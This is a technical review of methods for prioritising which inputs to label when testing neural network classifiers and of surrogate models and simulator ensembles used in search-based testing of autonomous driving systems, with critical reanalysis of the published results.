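Most of the effort in testing a neural network that classifies camera images or medical scans goes into labelling the inputs with the right answers, whereas each test of a lane-keeping controller needs a simulation. *RiskBlend* (Srinivasan and Raphael, 2026) describes a hospital that predicts which intensive-care patients will need readmission. A physician takes 10 to 15 minutes to check one prediction, so checking 2,000 would take 333 to 500 hours. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that several people often have to check the same label, which multiplies the effort.

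Engineers can run the network on the whole pool first and use how it processes each input to decide which ones to label. They rank the inputs by how likely the network is to be wrong, label from the top until the budget runs out, and leave the rest as the skipped set. A selector for driving simulations lacks this information because it has to choose tests before they are run. Most research on choosing inputs to label concerns classifiers, which choose one class from a fixed list.

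### The network's own confidence

A classifier outputs a probability for every class and chooses the class with the highest one. DeepGini, a score that Feng and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes:

DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_C²),

where C is the number of classes. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier knows three signs: stop, give way and speed limit. For a clear photograph it outputs 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so the score is 1 − (0.9604 + 0.0001 + 0.0001) = 0.04. For a blurred photograph it outputs 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01) = 0.58. Engineers would label the blurred photograph first.

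Other scores based on the same probabilities include the highest probability, the margin between the two highest, and the entropy, which also measures spread. With only two classes, all of them rank the inputs in the same order, because each depends only on how far the probability is from one half. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, tried four confidence scores on film reviews labelled positive or negative, and the results agreed to three decimal places. The choice of score also made little difference with more classes, so DeepGini can represent the whole group.

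### Distance, mutation and training history

A network can assign high confidence to its output for an input unlike any in its training data. Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed in 2019, measures how far the network's neuron activations on a new input are from those on the training data. A large distance suggests that the training data contained few similar inputs.

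How well this works depends on how engineers use the distance. Liu and colleagues ranked inputs directly by a distance-based version of surprise. On each of 14 combinations of dataset and network, their ranking scored within 0.03 of DeepGini on a quality measure with a maximum of 1. Li and colleagues converted surprise into a coverage measure, which favours inputs with levels of surprise that no earlier input has covered. Most of their surprise-based rankings performed close to random order, as expected, because a method that seeks every level of surprise also picks many ordinary inputs.

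Mutation testing measures how easily a network's answer to an input changes. Engineers make many slightly altered copies of the network, called mutants, and count how many give a different answer from the original. If 90 of 100 mutants agree with the original, the answer is stable. If most disagree, the input probably lies near the boundary between two classes.

Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, adapted this idea to networks whose internals the testers cannot see. They train a substitute network to imitate the answers of the one under test, which requires no human labels. They then add examples on which the two networks disagree and retrain the substitute until it agrees often enough. To create mutants of the substitute, they add noise to its weights, invert the activity of some neurons or swap neurons. They run mutants on each input until a statistical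 test gives a clear result. They report finding failures faster than with eight other methods, but they ranked only adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network.

Training produces slightly different versions of a network without any deliberate damage. Developers often save these versions, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Liu and colleagues measure how much the prediction for an input x varies across them:

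instability(x) = average over checkpoints m of ½ Σ_c |p_c⁽ᵐ⁾(x) − p_c⁽ᶠⁱⁿᵃˡ⁾(x)|.

If the final network assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes, and an earlier checkpoint assigns them 0.6 and 0.4, that checkpoint contributes a distance of 0.3.

Liu and colleagues' method, NCIP, uses 30 checkpoints. Late in training, the vectors that a network's last layer uses to recognise the classes tend to settle at equal angles to one another, a pattern known as neural collapse. Liu and colleagues measure how unequal the angles are at each checkpoint. They keep the final checkpoint and add others whose measurements differ as much as possible, so that the set covers different stages of the collapse. The final score adds instability to a measure of how close the two most likely classes are.

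### Learning from labelled errors

A learned ranker combines such signals. It trains on inputs that people have already labelled, each marked 1 if the network got it wrong and 0 if it got it right. For a new input, it estimates the probability of an error or outputs a score that ranks likely errors first. The labelled inputs should come from outside the network's training data, because a well-trained network makes almost no errors on the data it was trained on. Even then, 1,000 labelled inputs contain only about ten errors if the network is right 99% of the time.

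PRIMA, an early example introduced by Wang and colleagues in 2021, mutates both the network and the input images, records how the predictions change, and trains a ranking model on those records. The model learns from past errors which kinds of change matter, whereas simple mutation scoring counts every changed prediction equally.

*Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller method, GraphRank, which ranks the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. Some of its features come from the network under test: its class probabilities, their entropy and DeepGini score, and the entropy of its average prediction when random parts are switched off. Others, such as the number of links a node has and the predictions of a small separate classifier, do not depend on that network. GraphRank also averages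 the features over each node's neighbours, because linked nodes tend to belong to the same class.

Yang and colleagues divide the labelling budget into portions. They label the highest-ranked nodes with the first portion, add these labels to the training data and retrain the ranker before using the next portion. As with any selection loop, a weakness is that the ranker gets no new labels for nodes it wrongly places at the bottom.

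### Measuring a ranking

The usual measure is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD:

APFD = 1 − (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_M)/(N × M) + 1/(2N),

where N is the number of inputs, M is the number that the network gets wrong, and T₁ to T_M are the positions of those errors in the ranking. If two of ten inputs are errors and they appear in positions 1 and 4, APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80. Random order gives 0.5 on average.

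A perfect ranking scores 1 − M/(2N), which is 0.90 in this example, so the best possible score falls as errors become more common. If one ranking scores 0.01 higher than another, its errors appear earlier by an average of 1% of the pool, or 100 places in a pool of 10,000.

APFD scores the ranking of the whole list, but an engineer who can label only 500 inputs needs to know how many errors are in the first 500. Liu and colleagues therefore also measure the ranking's quality within the first 500 inputs. Their measure, RAUC, is the area under the curve of errors found against inputs labelled, divided by the area for a perfect ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

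### Simple scores against learned rankers

Li and colleagues ran the widest comparison among these studies, testing their own method against 23 earlier ones in 18 settings. They used four image datasets and two text datasets, each in three versions: the original, one with natural corruptions such as noise and blur, and one with half the inputs replaced by adversarial ones. The newer methods had no consistent advantage over simple confidence scores. The margin and entropy scores had an average rank of 5.8, as did PRIMA, which ran in only nine of the settings. The other specialised methods had average ranks between 7.9 and 10.7.

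The new method, DuFP, combines two kinds of uncertainty. A score for one kind can miss the other. Some scans are ambiguous because they lie between "benign" and "malignant". A scan from a new machine may instead be atypical, meaning that it lies far from both classes. If it is still closer to one class than the other, the network may classify it confidently.

DuFP compares inputs by their activity in the network's last hidden layer. For each class, it measures how far the input is from nearby training examples and converts the distance into a density. The ambiguity score is the estimated probability of the strongest rival class divided by that of the predicted class. The atypicality score is 1 divided by the density of the predicted class around the input. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, DuFP combines them as

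score = (1 − λ) × ambiguity + λ × atypicality,

with λ usually set to 0.2. It ranked first in 14 of the 18 settings and second in the other four. The table gives APFD on the three datasets where PRIMA also ran: clothing (Fashion-MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN). The perfect scores are calculated from the networks' published accuracy.

| Ranking | Clothing, original | Objects, original | House numbers, original | Clothing, attacked | Objects, attacked | House numbers, attacked |
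|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.837 | 0.772 | 0.887 | 0.516 | 0.496 | 0.503 |
| PRIMA | 0.854 | 0.700 | 0.825 | 0.595 | 0.564 | 0.586 |
| DuFP | 0.875 | 0.788 | 0.909 | 0.668 | 0.556 | 0.658 |
| Perfect order | 0.962 | 0.902 | 0.977 | | | |

On the original data, DeepGini beat PRIMA on two of the three datasets. DuFP beat DeepGini on all six original datasets, but by only 0.005 to 0.049. On CIFAR-10, the improvement moves the average position of an error from about 2,280 to about 2,120 in a list of 10,000.

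The results for NCIP follow a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues used seven datasets, with two networks for each, and included TDPR, a learned ranker whose features describe how the network's prediction for each input changed during training. The averages for the original data are calculated from their results.

| Ranking | Average RAUC, original data | Average RAUC, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
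| Random order | 0.556 | 0.834 |
| DeepGini | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| Surprise adequacy, distance-based | 0.878 | 0.898 |
| TDPR | 0.875 | 0.946 |
| NCIP | 0.909 | 0.937 |

DeepGini beat TDPR on eight of the 14 combinations of dataset and network, lost on five and tied on one. NCIP beat every other method on 13 of the 14. Its largest gain over DeepGini was on film reviews with a transformer network, raising RAUC from 0.725 to 0.844. On the other 13 combinations, the average gain was about 0.02. Instability alone averaged 0.885, almost the same as DeepGini. Most of the improvement came from choosing the checkpoints carefully.

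In defence of learned rankers, Yang and colleagues reasonably argue that confidence is only as reliable as the network that produces it, so a ranker for a poor network needs information from elsewhere. PRIMA and TDPR both clearly beat DeepGini on the attacked images, which supports this argument. On ordinary data from a good network, however, a learned ranker may add little to a score that takes one line of code and needs no labelled errors.

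Computing time seldom determines which method to use. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, DeepGini took less than a tenth of a second, DuFP took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes, and PRIMA took between 32 and 71 minutes. If a physician needs ten minutes to label each input, even PRIMA's longest run takes only about as long as labeling seven inputs. Access to the network restricts the choice more. NCIP, for example, needs saved checkpoints, which a company that buys a finished network usually doesn't have.

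### Errors that an update introduces

RiskBlend ranks inputs by how likely they are to be negative flips, which are inputs that the old version of a model got right and the new one gets wrong. Srinivasan and Raphael tested it on tabular data with two classes, using conventional classifiers such as decision trees and logistic regression, so the results don't show how it performs on neural networks.

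RiskBlend combines four signals. Prediction shift is the change in the predicted probability between the two versions. Boundary shift also accounts for whether the predicted class changed and how close the probability is to the threshold of 0.5. History risk is high for inputs close to known negative flips in a labelled validation set. Neighbourhood change measures how an input's 15 nearest training examples differ between the old and new training sets. RiskBlend weights each signal in proportion to the square of its APFD on the validation set.

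Srinivasan and Raphael did 1,200 runs, covering every combination of four datasets, four kinds of update, five classifiers and 15 random seeds. RiskBlend had the highest average APFD in each of the 80 combinations of dataset, update and classifier. It averaged 0.924 on hospital readmissions, compared with 0.767 for DeepGini, and 0.860 on credit-card defaults, compared with DeepGini's 0.636.

The comparison favours RiskBlend because the other methods, except random order, use only the new version and target all its errors, including those the old version also made. A negative flip can occur only where the two versions disagree, and engineers can find every disagreement without labelling any inputs. A simple rule would be to label all the disagreements first, in random order. This would give an APFD of about 1 − d/2, where d is the share of inputs on which the versions disagree.

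The published figures allow a rough estimate of this rule's score. Negative flips made up about 3.6% of inputs on the bank-marketing data and 14% on the credit-card data. If each update repaired as many predictions as it broke, the versions would disagree on 7.2% and 28% of inputs, and the rule would score about 0.96 and 0.86. RiskBlend scored 0.956 and 0.860. The estimate depends on the assumption about repairs, but suggests most of RiskBlend's advantage could come from disagreement alone.

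Removing each signal in turn supports the same conclusion. Removing boundary shift, which records whether the predicted class changed, lowered APFD by 0.033 to 0.075. Removing history risk lowered it by at most 0.023, and removing either of the other two signals slightly improved the result. It makes sense to compare RiskBlend with the disagreement rule before using it.

### Predicting the effect of combined disturbances

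Sometimes engineers already have the labels but have too many tests to run. For example, they can blur or darken a labelled photograph of a stop sign without changing its label. But blur, glare and a change of scale may occur together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Three disturbances at six levels each, counting zero as a level, give 6³ = 216 combinations. Running all of them on 10,000 images takes 2.16 million predictions.

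*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) presents TestifAI, a tool that tests a network on only some combinations of disturbances and predicts the results for the rest. It tests the network on the undisturbed images, the 15 cases with one disturbance and the 75 cases with two. It then trains a random forest on these results to predict the share of correct answers in the 125 cases with three. The forest is a surrogate model because its predictions replace the tests on those 125 cases.

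If the disturbances acted independently, multiplying the network's success rates under each one would give its success rate under all of them. For example, success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, on images with all three disturbances. But one disturbance can make another more or less harmful, so the forest learns these interactions from the pairs.

Arif and colleagues tested the tool on five tasks, including German traffic signs and objects in city driving scenes. They report an overall error below 7%, with the network making 60% to 80% fewer predictions. Part of this reduction comes from stopping a test early once its success rate has settled. The tool also worked with four disturbances, which have 1,296 combinations.

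The prediction error was largest in the region where all three disturbances are at level 3 or above, which is where safety engineers most need accurate predictions. It reached 0.109 there, and an overestimate of that size would make a 60% success rate look like 71%. Overestimates are likely in this region because a random forest averages results from its training data, so it cannot predict a success rate below the worst one in that data, and three strong disturbances together may do more damage than any pair. The direction of the reported errors is unclear because the paper defines an error as the predicted rate minus the true rate but then describes positive errors as underestimates.

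Arif and colleagues also chose the forest's settings by checking them against real results for three disturbances, which a user who follows the method strictly would not have. They found that adding a modest number of such tests improves the predictions, so it makes sense to run some in the severe region anyway. Strong combinations can also make an image unrecognisable to a person, in which case a wrong answer is weak evidence about the network. TestifAI can exclude images with a poor realism score, but images with the same score were not always equally recognisable, so a person still has to set the limit.

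### Confident errors

Any method that ranks the least confident predictions first puts confident errors near the bottom. If stickers on a stop sign lead the traffic-sign classifier to output "speed limit" with a probability of 0.98, the image's DeepGini score is 0.04, the same as for the clear photograph the classifier got right. An engineer who labels only the top fifth of the list will never check that image. Liu and colleagues add that labeling effort also goes to inputs on which the network is unsure but correct.

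This can be serious when images have been attacked. On the three attacked datasets in the first table, DeepGini scored between 0.496 and 0.516, no better than random order. It scored 0.843 after the attacks on ImageNet-100, a harder set with 100 classes, but this is weak evidence that confidence withstands attacks, because many of them must have failed. Half the images had come from an attack, yet DuFP's score of 0.851 on the same images is possible only if at most 30% of them were errors.

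Most test pools contain few deliberate attacks, and natural corruption did less harm than attacks did. On corrupted CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, DeepGini scored 0.701 and 0.878. DuFP, which also looks for atypical inputs, improved on DeepGini by only 0.006 to 0.024 across the six corrupted datasets. Confidence therefore separates many errors from correct answers even when images are noisy or blurred, though these averages don't show how many of the errors left at the bottom of the list were made with high confidence.

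Other signals can find some confident errors but not all. Mutation and checkpoint scores flag inputs whose answers change between mutants (slightly altered copies of the network) or between stages of training. If a network has never seen a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, it may make the same mistake throughout training, and its mutants may share it. Distance from the training data could reveal this case, because the image is unusual. It would not help if annotators had mislabelled such pedestrians as cyclists in the training data, because the image would then be close to examples with the same wrong label. Engineers have to label a random sample of the inputs on which the network is confident to learn how often such errors occur.

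### Misclassifications and hazards

All these rankings treat every wrong answer alike. If a car mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, the error may not matter, because the car brakes for both, but mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow could kill someone. A ranking can have an excellent APFD because it finds hundreds of harmless errors early, even if it leaves the few dangerous ones at the bottom. Engineers can weight failures by severity, but they first need to decide which confusions are dangerous.

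One way to compare methods for choosing inputs is to count the types of error they find. Liu and colleagues define a type as a pair of classes, the correct one and the one the network chose. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, which gives 9,900 possible pairs. Labelling the 5% of images that each method ranked highest revealed 374 types with NCIP and 360 with DeepGini. Engineers could list the dangerous pairs and check how many appear among the labelled inputs. However, a pair of classes is a crude description of a failure mode because it leaves out conditions such as heavy rain or a low sun.

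The methods also don't carry over directly to many components that can injure people. A pedestrian detector has to find people in the image as well as classify them. If it misses someone, it may output no box for that person, and so no class probabilities from which to calculate a DeepGini score. A lane-keeping network outputs a steering angle, and Li and colleagues note that DuFP cannot handle such outputs because they have no predicted class.

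Whether an error is a hazard also depends on what the vehicle does next. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one video frame and detects them in the next may cause no change in braking. The same error over 20 consecutive frames could cause a collision. Engineers cannot distinguish these cases using labels for single images, so they still have to test the detector inside a driving system.

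## Using predictions in place of simulation runs

Tests of a detector inside a driving system usually run in simulation, and a realistic simulation of one traffic scene takes from tens of seconds to several minutes. The selectors for lane-keeping tests saved time by choosing which roads to simulate, but engineers still had to simulate those roads to find out whether the car left the lane. With a surrogate model, engineers can record the model's prediction as the test result without running the simulation.

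### Breeding dangerous scenes

Researchers mostly use such surrogates in search-based testing, in which a program generates scenes and creates new ones from the most dangerous. For example, a test of emergency braking might have a pedestrian cross in front of the car. Three numbers define each scene: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance between them when the pedestrian steps out. The program generates 20 scenes, simulates them, and scores each with a fitness function, such as the smallest distance between car and pedestrian. It keeps the most dangerous scenes and creates new ones by combining numbers from two of them and changing a few slightly. At 30 seconds a run, a three-hour campaign allows 360 runs, or 18 generations of 20 scenes.

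A surrogate can direct this search by predicting where dangerous scenes lie, so that the program simulates more scenes there, or it can replace a simulation run by supplying the score itself. If it only directs the search, a bad prediction wastes runs or leaves a region unexplored, but every reported failure has occurred in the simulator. A bad prediction becomes a false result when the surrogate supplies the score. The search also creates no new scenes from a scene wrongly scored as safe, so it may never reach similar failures.

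*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) sorts 14 papers by how they used surrogates. Eight used them to supply scores, three to direct the creation of new scenes, and three to choose which scenes to keep or start from. All 14 used simulated models of the system under test, and only one claimed that its method also works with real hardware.

### The interval rule

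In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) give a rule for when a prediction may replace a run. Their fitness score is zero or above for a pass and below zero for a failure. They train the surrogate on 80% of the tests they have run and use the other 20% to calculate its mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and true scores. For each new test, they take the interval from the prediction minus this error to the prediction plus this error. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, they accept the prediction. Otherwise they run the test.

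Suppose a braking test passes if the car stays at least one metre from the pedestrian. The score is then the smallest distance between them minus one metre. Suppose also that the surrogate's mean absolute error is 0.4 metres.

| Scene | Predicted score | Interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 m | +1.1 to +1.9 m | Record a pass |
| B | +0.3 m | −0.1 to +0.7 m | Run the simulation |
| C | −0.6 m | −1.0 to −0.2 m | Record a failure |

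After running scene B, the engineers add its true score to the training data and retrain the surrogate. They leave out the predicted scores of A and C so that the surrogate is not trained on its own predictions.

The rule is less cautious than it looks, because individual errors can be larger than the mean error. If the surrogate's errors follow a bell curve, an interval this wide contains the true score only about 58% of the time. Scene A is still safe to accept, since its chance of being a failure is around 0.1%. But the rule would also accept scenes with a predicted score just above +0.4 metres, and about one in five of those would fail. Making the interval three times as wide would reduce the failure rate among scenes that are only just accepted to less than 1%, but it would require more simulation runs.

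Jodat and colleagues found that no single type of surrogate was always best, so they trained seven types, including random forests and a small neural network, and used whichever had the lowest error at the time. With the same budget, this produced datasets at least 33% larger and at least 28% more accurate than the individual types did. Choosing the surrogate this way also makes the interval slightly too narrow, because they used the same held-out tests to choose the surrogate and to measure its error, which is likely to be lower on those tests than on new ones.

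They wanted the larger datasets to learn rules that explain failures. Some failures are spurious because the test breaks an assumption about how people use the system. For an aircraft autopilot that has to reach a set altitude, their method learned that tests fail when the pilot points the nose down and applies almost no throttle. According to the aircraft's handbook, it can't climb that way, so these failures reveal no fault. On a set of control-system models, the learned rules predicted failures with a precision of 72% and a recall of 88%. Neither their industrial autopilot nor their network router involves road traffic, so these figures don't apply to driving.

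### Repeating two earlier studies

Nejati and colleagues also repeated two of their earlier studies. The first concerned a tool that uses decision trees to direct the search. Each tree learns from the scenes simulated so far which input ranges produce the most dangerous results, and the search continues inside those ranges.

The original study tested emergency braking for 24 hours. The tool found 731 distinct failures, while the same search without trees found 411. The repeat tested a car parking itself as a pedestrian appeared from behind a parked vehicle. In five hours, the tool found 1,733 failures, compared with 639 without trees. Its advantage grew from 1.8 times to 2.7 times on a different system, which is good evidence that directing a search with a surrogate helps.

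Both studies defined "distinct" loosely, though, counting two failures separately if any input differed, even if the only difference was a centimetre per second in the pedestrian's speed. Other results did not replicate. In the original study, the tool's best scenes were spread more evenly between near misses and high-speed impacts, but there was almost no difference in the repeat. Nejati and colleagues conclude, in part, that some of their measures were unsuitable for comparing differently sized groups of scenes.

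The second study compared the results of a tool called ARIsTEO in three yearly editions of a tool competition. ARIsTEO searches a surrogate of a control system for violations and then checks them on the original model. Most results were stable, but some changed because of mistakes in the set-up, and a mistake in the test oracle can make a surrogate look very effective. For one requirement about the distance between cars, ARIsTEO found a violation in all 50 trials in 2020 and in none in the next two years. In 2020 someone had typed the two cars' positions in the wrong order, so almost any drive violated the requirement.

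### Replacing only the perception part

A surrogate for the whole drive has to learn how perception, planning, steering, braking and the pedestrian's movements together determine the outcome. Engineers can simplify the learning task by replacing only the perception part. In a realistic simulation, the computer renders camera images or laser scans, and the car's neural networks process them to find other road users. A perception surrogate skips both steps and predicts the detector's output from the pedestrian's true position, the lighting and how much of the pedestrian is hidden. The predicted output may be a slightly wrong position or no detection at all.

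The real planning and braking software then acts on the predicted report, so the simulator still calculates whether the car hits the pedestrian. Training data are also easier to collect, because a 20-second drive at ten frames a second provides 200 examples of what the detector reports but only one of how a drive ends.

The main difficulty is that detection errors persist from frame to frame. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in ten. If the surrogate treats each frame as a separate draw, 20 misses in a row have a probability of 0.1²⁰, so they will practically never occur in testing. But a pedestrian in dark clothing at night may be hard to detect in all 20 frames. The surrogate therefore needs to account for what the detector reported in earlier frames, as well as match its average error rate.

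### Forecasting misbehaviour from near misses

A drive that ends without a collision can still contain a moment when a small change would have caused one. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi et al., 2025) uses such moments to direct further simulation. Its tool, Foresee, calculates where road users' paths could have met, using their recorded positions, speeds and turning rates rather than a trained model.

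Foresee first finds vehicles that came within 10 metres of the car under test and pedestrians who came within 50 metres. It then checks whether their paths crossed the car's path. If they didn't cross, it varies the car's speed and turning rate slightly and checks whether any of the altered paths passes within two metres of the other road user. It ranks the riskiest moments and cuts a clip of six or ten seconds around each. It then runs four altered versions of each clip, in which the nearest road user is a different model of vehicle or steers differently.

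Foresee was tested in CARLA, a simulator with realistic city streets, on two driving systems based on neural networks. With ten-second clips and up to four risky moments per drive, Foresee found an average of 122 collisions, compared with 53 when moments were chosen at random. SelfOracle, a learned predictor that flags camera images unlike those in its training data, found 88. For one of the two driving systems, however, Foresee found only seven more collisions than random choice (28 versus 21).

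On the other system, Naziri and colleagues also tried a clip around every second of every drive. This exhaustive search took about 43 days of computing over three repetitions, including time spent on six-second clips. With ten-second clips it found about 233 collisions. Foresee found 94, or about 40% of that number. Foresee therefore suits a team that wants to find some failures quickly. It does not show that the unexamined parts of a drive are safe, because most of the collisions the exhaustive search found were in those parts.

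Every collision Foresee reports has occurred in a simulation, so a bad forecast cannot create a false result. The altered scenarios still need checking, because Foresee may give the nearest vehicle any steering angle the simulator allows. If that vehicle swerves into the car under test from the next lane, even a perfect driver might not avoid the collision.

### Discarding scenes on which simulators disagree

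A failure in one simulator may not occur in another. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives the example of a 70-metre road with three bends, where the same lane-keeping network stays in its lane in the Udacity simulator but leaves it in two others, BeamNG and Donkey. The paper's method, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators as it searches for failures. It favours roads on which the car strays far from the centre of its lane, and by similar amounts, in both simulators.

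A failure counts as valid if it also occurs in all five runs in a simulator that the search did not use. Across three lane-keeping networks, an average of 70% of the MultiSim failures checked were valid, compared with 47% when the search used one simulator. The result depended heavily on which simulators were paired. With BeamNG and Donkey, about 98% were valid for two of the networks but only about 26% for the third.

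Running every road twice is slow, so Sorokin and colleagues trained a random forest to predict disagreement from the shape of the road. The training data for each network contained between 766 and 1,162 roads, with roughly equal numbers of agreements and disagreements. During the search, MultiSim discards a road without running it if the predicted probability of disagreement is above 0.7.

| Network under test | Valid failures without predictor | Valid failures with predictor | Share valid without predictor | Share valid with predictor |
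|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| ViT | 15.5 | 15.8 | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| TCP | 4.1 | 8.3 | 25.9% | 44.3% |

The published average gain of 38% in valid failures comes almost entirely from TCP, where the number doubled from a very low base. For the other two networks, the predictor made little difference.

Discarding these roads is also risky for a safety-critical component. When Sorokin and colleagues mapped the roads by curvature and number of turns, the predicted disagreements lay between the regions where the car passed and those where it failed. Engineers most need to understand these borderline cases. If one of the two simulators models tyres or cameras better than the other, a failure that occurs only in that simulator may be real, and MultiSim will have discarded the road without simulating it.

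### Choosing a simulator for each scene

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), the successor to MultiSim, instead sends doubtful scenes to the more realistic of two simulators. It pairs a fast, simplified (low-fidelity) simulator with a slow, realistic (high-fidelity) one. A classifier predicts whether the two would give the same verdict on a scene, but does not have to predict the verdict itself. The paper counts high-fidelity results as correct and does not address the gap between simulation and the road.

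The experiments used two driving systems that also run on research vehicles. Autoware Mini drove in CARLA and in a basic simulator that gives it the true positions of obstacles, which is equivalent to an error-free perception surrogate. Its test scenarios were emergency braking for a pedestrian and a slower car cutting in. FrenetiX, a program that plans a car's path, changed lanes on a motorway in BeamNG and in CommonRoad, a simple two-dimensional simulator. The low-fidelity runs were 1.8 to 4 times faster, so a scene that skips high fidelity still takes up to 56% of the time of a high-fidelity run.

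SimFusion works in two stages. In the first, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenes in both simulators, 1,184 runs in all, labelled each scene "agree" or "disagree", and trained a classifier for each kind of scene. In the second, the search runs as follows:

1. The program generates a population of scenes.
2. The classifier estimates the probability that the simulators agree on each scene.
3. If the probability is above 0.8, the scene runs in low fidelity. Otherwise it runs in high fidelity.
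4. The program scores the scenes, keeps the most dangerous and breeds the next generation.
5. When the time is up, the researchers rerun the failures found in low fidelity in the high-fidelity simulator and count only those that it confirms.

For emergency braking, the classifier compares a new scene with the seven most similar scenes in its training data. If all seven count equally, at least six must be labelled "agree" before the program accepts the low-fidelity result.

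The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenes for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of these scenes passed in both simulators, and only about ten of the 592 scenes failed in both. The figures reported by Sorokin and colleagues imply that the low-fidelity simulators reported false failures more often than they missed real ones, although the paper states the opposite. For one of the systems, 6.5% of low-fidelity failures were real, and these made up 11.3% of all real failures, so there must have been more false failures than missed ones. Whether the statement or the figures are right, the low-fidelity simulators caught at most about a quarter of the real failures.

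### More failures, but not always more kinds

Sorokin and colleagues ran each approach six times on each of the three kinds of scene, and each run lasted between 2.5 and 6 hours. Their surrogate baseline uses the interval rule with a model trained on the high-fidelity results. They grouped the failures into clusters by features such as speed, braking and closest distance, then calculated the share of clusters that each approach reached.

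| Approach | Braking: failures | Braking: clusters | Cut-in: failures | Cut-in: clusters | Lane change: failures | Lane change: clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fidelity only | 17 | 23% | 0 | 0% | 6 | 22% |
| High fidelity only | 76 | 60% | 129 | 83% | 16 | 77% |
| Surrogate baseline | 164 | 11% | 88 | 17% | 37 | 55% |
| SimFusion | 247 | 94% | 177 | 100% | 44 | 88% |

On average across the three, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as high-fidelity testing alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate baseline. It made 3,085 high-fidelity runs in total instead of 4,500, a reduction of 31%.

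On emergency braking, the surrogate baseline found 164 failures and high-fidelity testing found 76, but the baseline covered only 11% of the clusters, compared with 60% for high-fidelity testing. The baseline evaluated fewer scenes (310 against 360), so skipping runs to save time does not explain its extra failures. More than half of its scenes failed, mostly in similar ways. An engineer who compared only the number of failures would choose the approach that missed most of the known failure modes.

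The cluster figures favour SimFusion to some extent, because the clusters come from the pooled failures of all four approaches and SimFusion found about half of the pooled braking failures. A figure of 100% means only that SimFusion reached every cluster that any of the four approaches found. Its braking failures were also unevenly spread, with many in a few clusters and few in the rest.

Some of the counted failures are not dangerous. In the lane-change scene, a test fails if the car comes within half a metre of another vehicle, but also if it ends more than two metres from its goal.

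### How much the classifier contributes

Sorokin and colleagues also tested a version of SimFusion that chose the simulator at random instead of using the classifier. SimFusion found 17% more failures than this version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. Most of the gain over high-fidelity testing alone seems to come from mixing two simulators, although the researchers attribute the gains to the classifier. For FrenetiX, SimFusion found 44 failures, which implies about 36 for random choice, while high-fidelity testing alone found 16. Mixing simulators without prediction therefore accounts for around 20 of the 28 extra failures. A similar calculation for Autoware Mini gives about the same share.

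Saved time can't explain all of the gain either. In the cut-in scene, SimFusion found more failures than high-fidelity testing even though it ran 305 scenes against 320. Scores from a second simulator may help by moving the search out of places where it would get stuck, but the study doesn't test this.

The classifier must also save more time than its training data takes to collect. Collecting the paired runs for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. Spreading that time over six campaigns raises the time per braking failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the surrogate baseline, including its own training. With only one three-hour campaign, the time per failure would be about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds for high-fidelity testing alone. SimFusion would be faster than high-fidelity testing alone from the second campaign, unless changes to the driving system required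 new paired runs. These times exclude the high-fidelity runs that confirm low-fidelity failures.

### Failures recorded as passes

The classifier makes a dangerous error when it predicts agreement on a scene that fails only in high fidelity, because the scene then runs only in low fidelity and the program records a pass. Wrongly predicting disagreement wastes a high-fidelity run but doesn't hide a failure. Sorokin and colleagues set the 0.8 threshold with the Youden index, which gives equal weight to the two error rates.

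To measure the dangerous error, they took a sample of scenes that had skipped high fidelity because they passed in low fidelity, and ran them in high fidelity. Missed failures made up 20% of the sampled scenes in emergency braking and 16% in the lane-change scene. They don't give the sample sizes, so the uncertainty could be large.

The published run counts allow a rough estimate of failure recall. Over the six braking campaigns, about 1,010 of 2,458 scenes ran only in low fidelity. If all of these passed in low fidelity, a miss rate of 20% would mean about 200 missed failures alongside the 1,481 found, a recall of 88%. The same calculation for the lane change gives 81%. Recall at these levels is useful in a search for faults to repair, but the German carmaker required 99% before letting a selector skip tests of its control unit.

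A separate audit of the classifier is harder to interpret. Sorokin and colleagues took ten scenes per configuration from the search, ran each in the simulator that had not yet run it, and compared the result with the prediction. For emergency braking, the classifier's recall was 0.72, compared with 0.97 on the data collected beforehand, and its precision was 0.76, compared with 0.79. With so few scenes, one different outcome could change either figure by ten percentage points or more. No fraction of ten or fewer cases rounds to 0.72, so the published figures must be averages or come from more scenes than the description suggests.

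The paper doesn't specify which outcome counts as positive, and the meaning of the fall in recall depends on this. If "disagree" is positive, the classifier went from missing 3% of disagreements to missing 28%, which would be alarming. If "agree" is positive, the dangerous error, a missed disagreement, would lower precision, which hardly changed, and the lower recall means that more scenes than necessary went to high-fidelity simulation.

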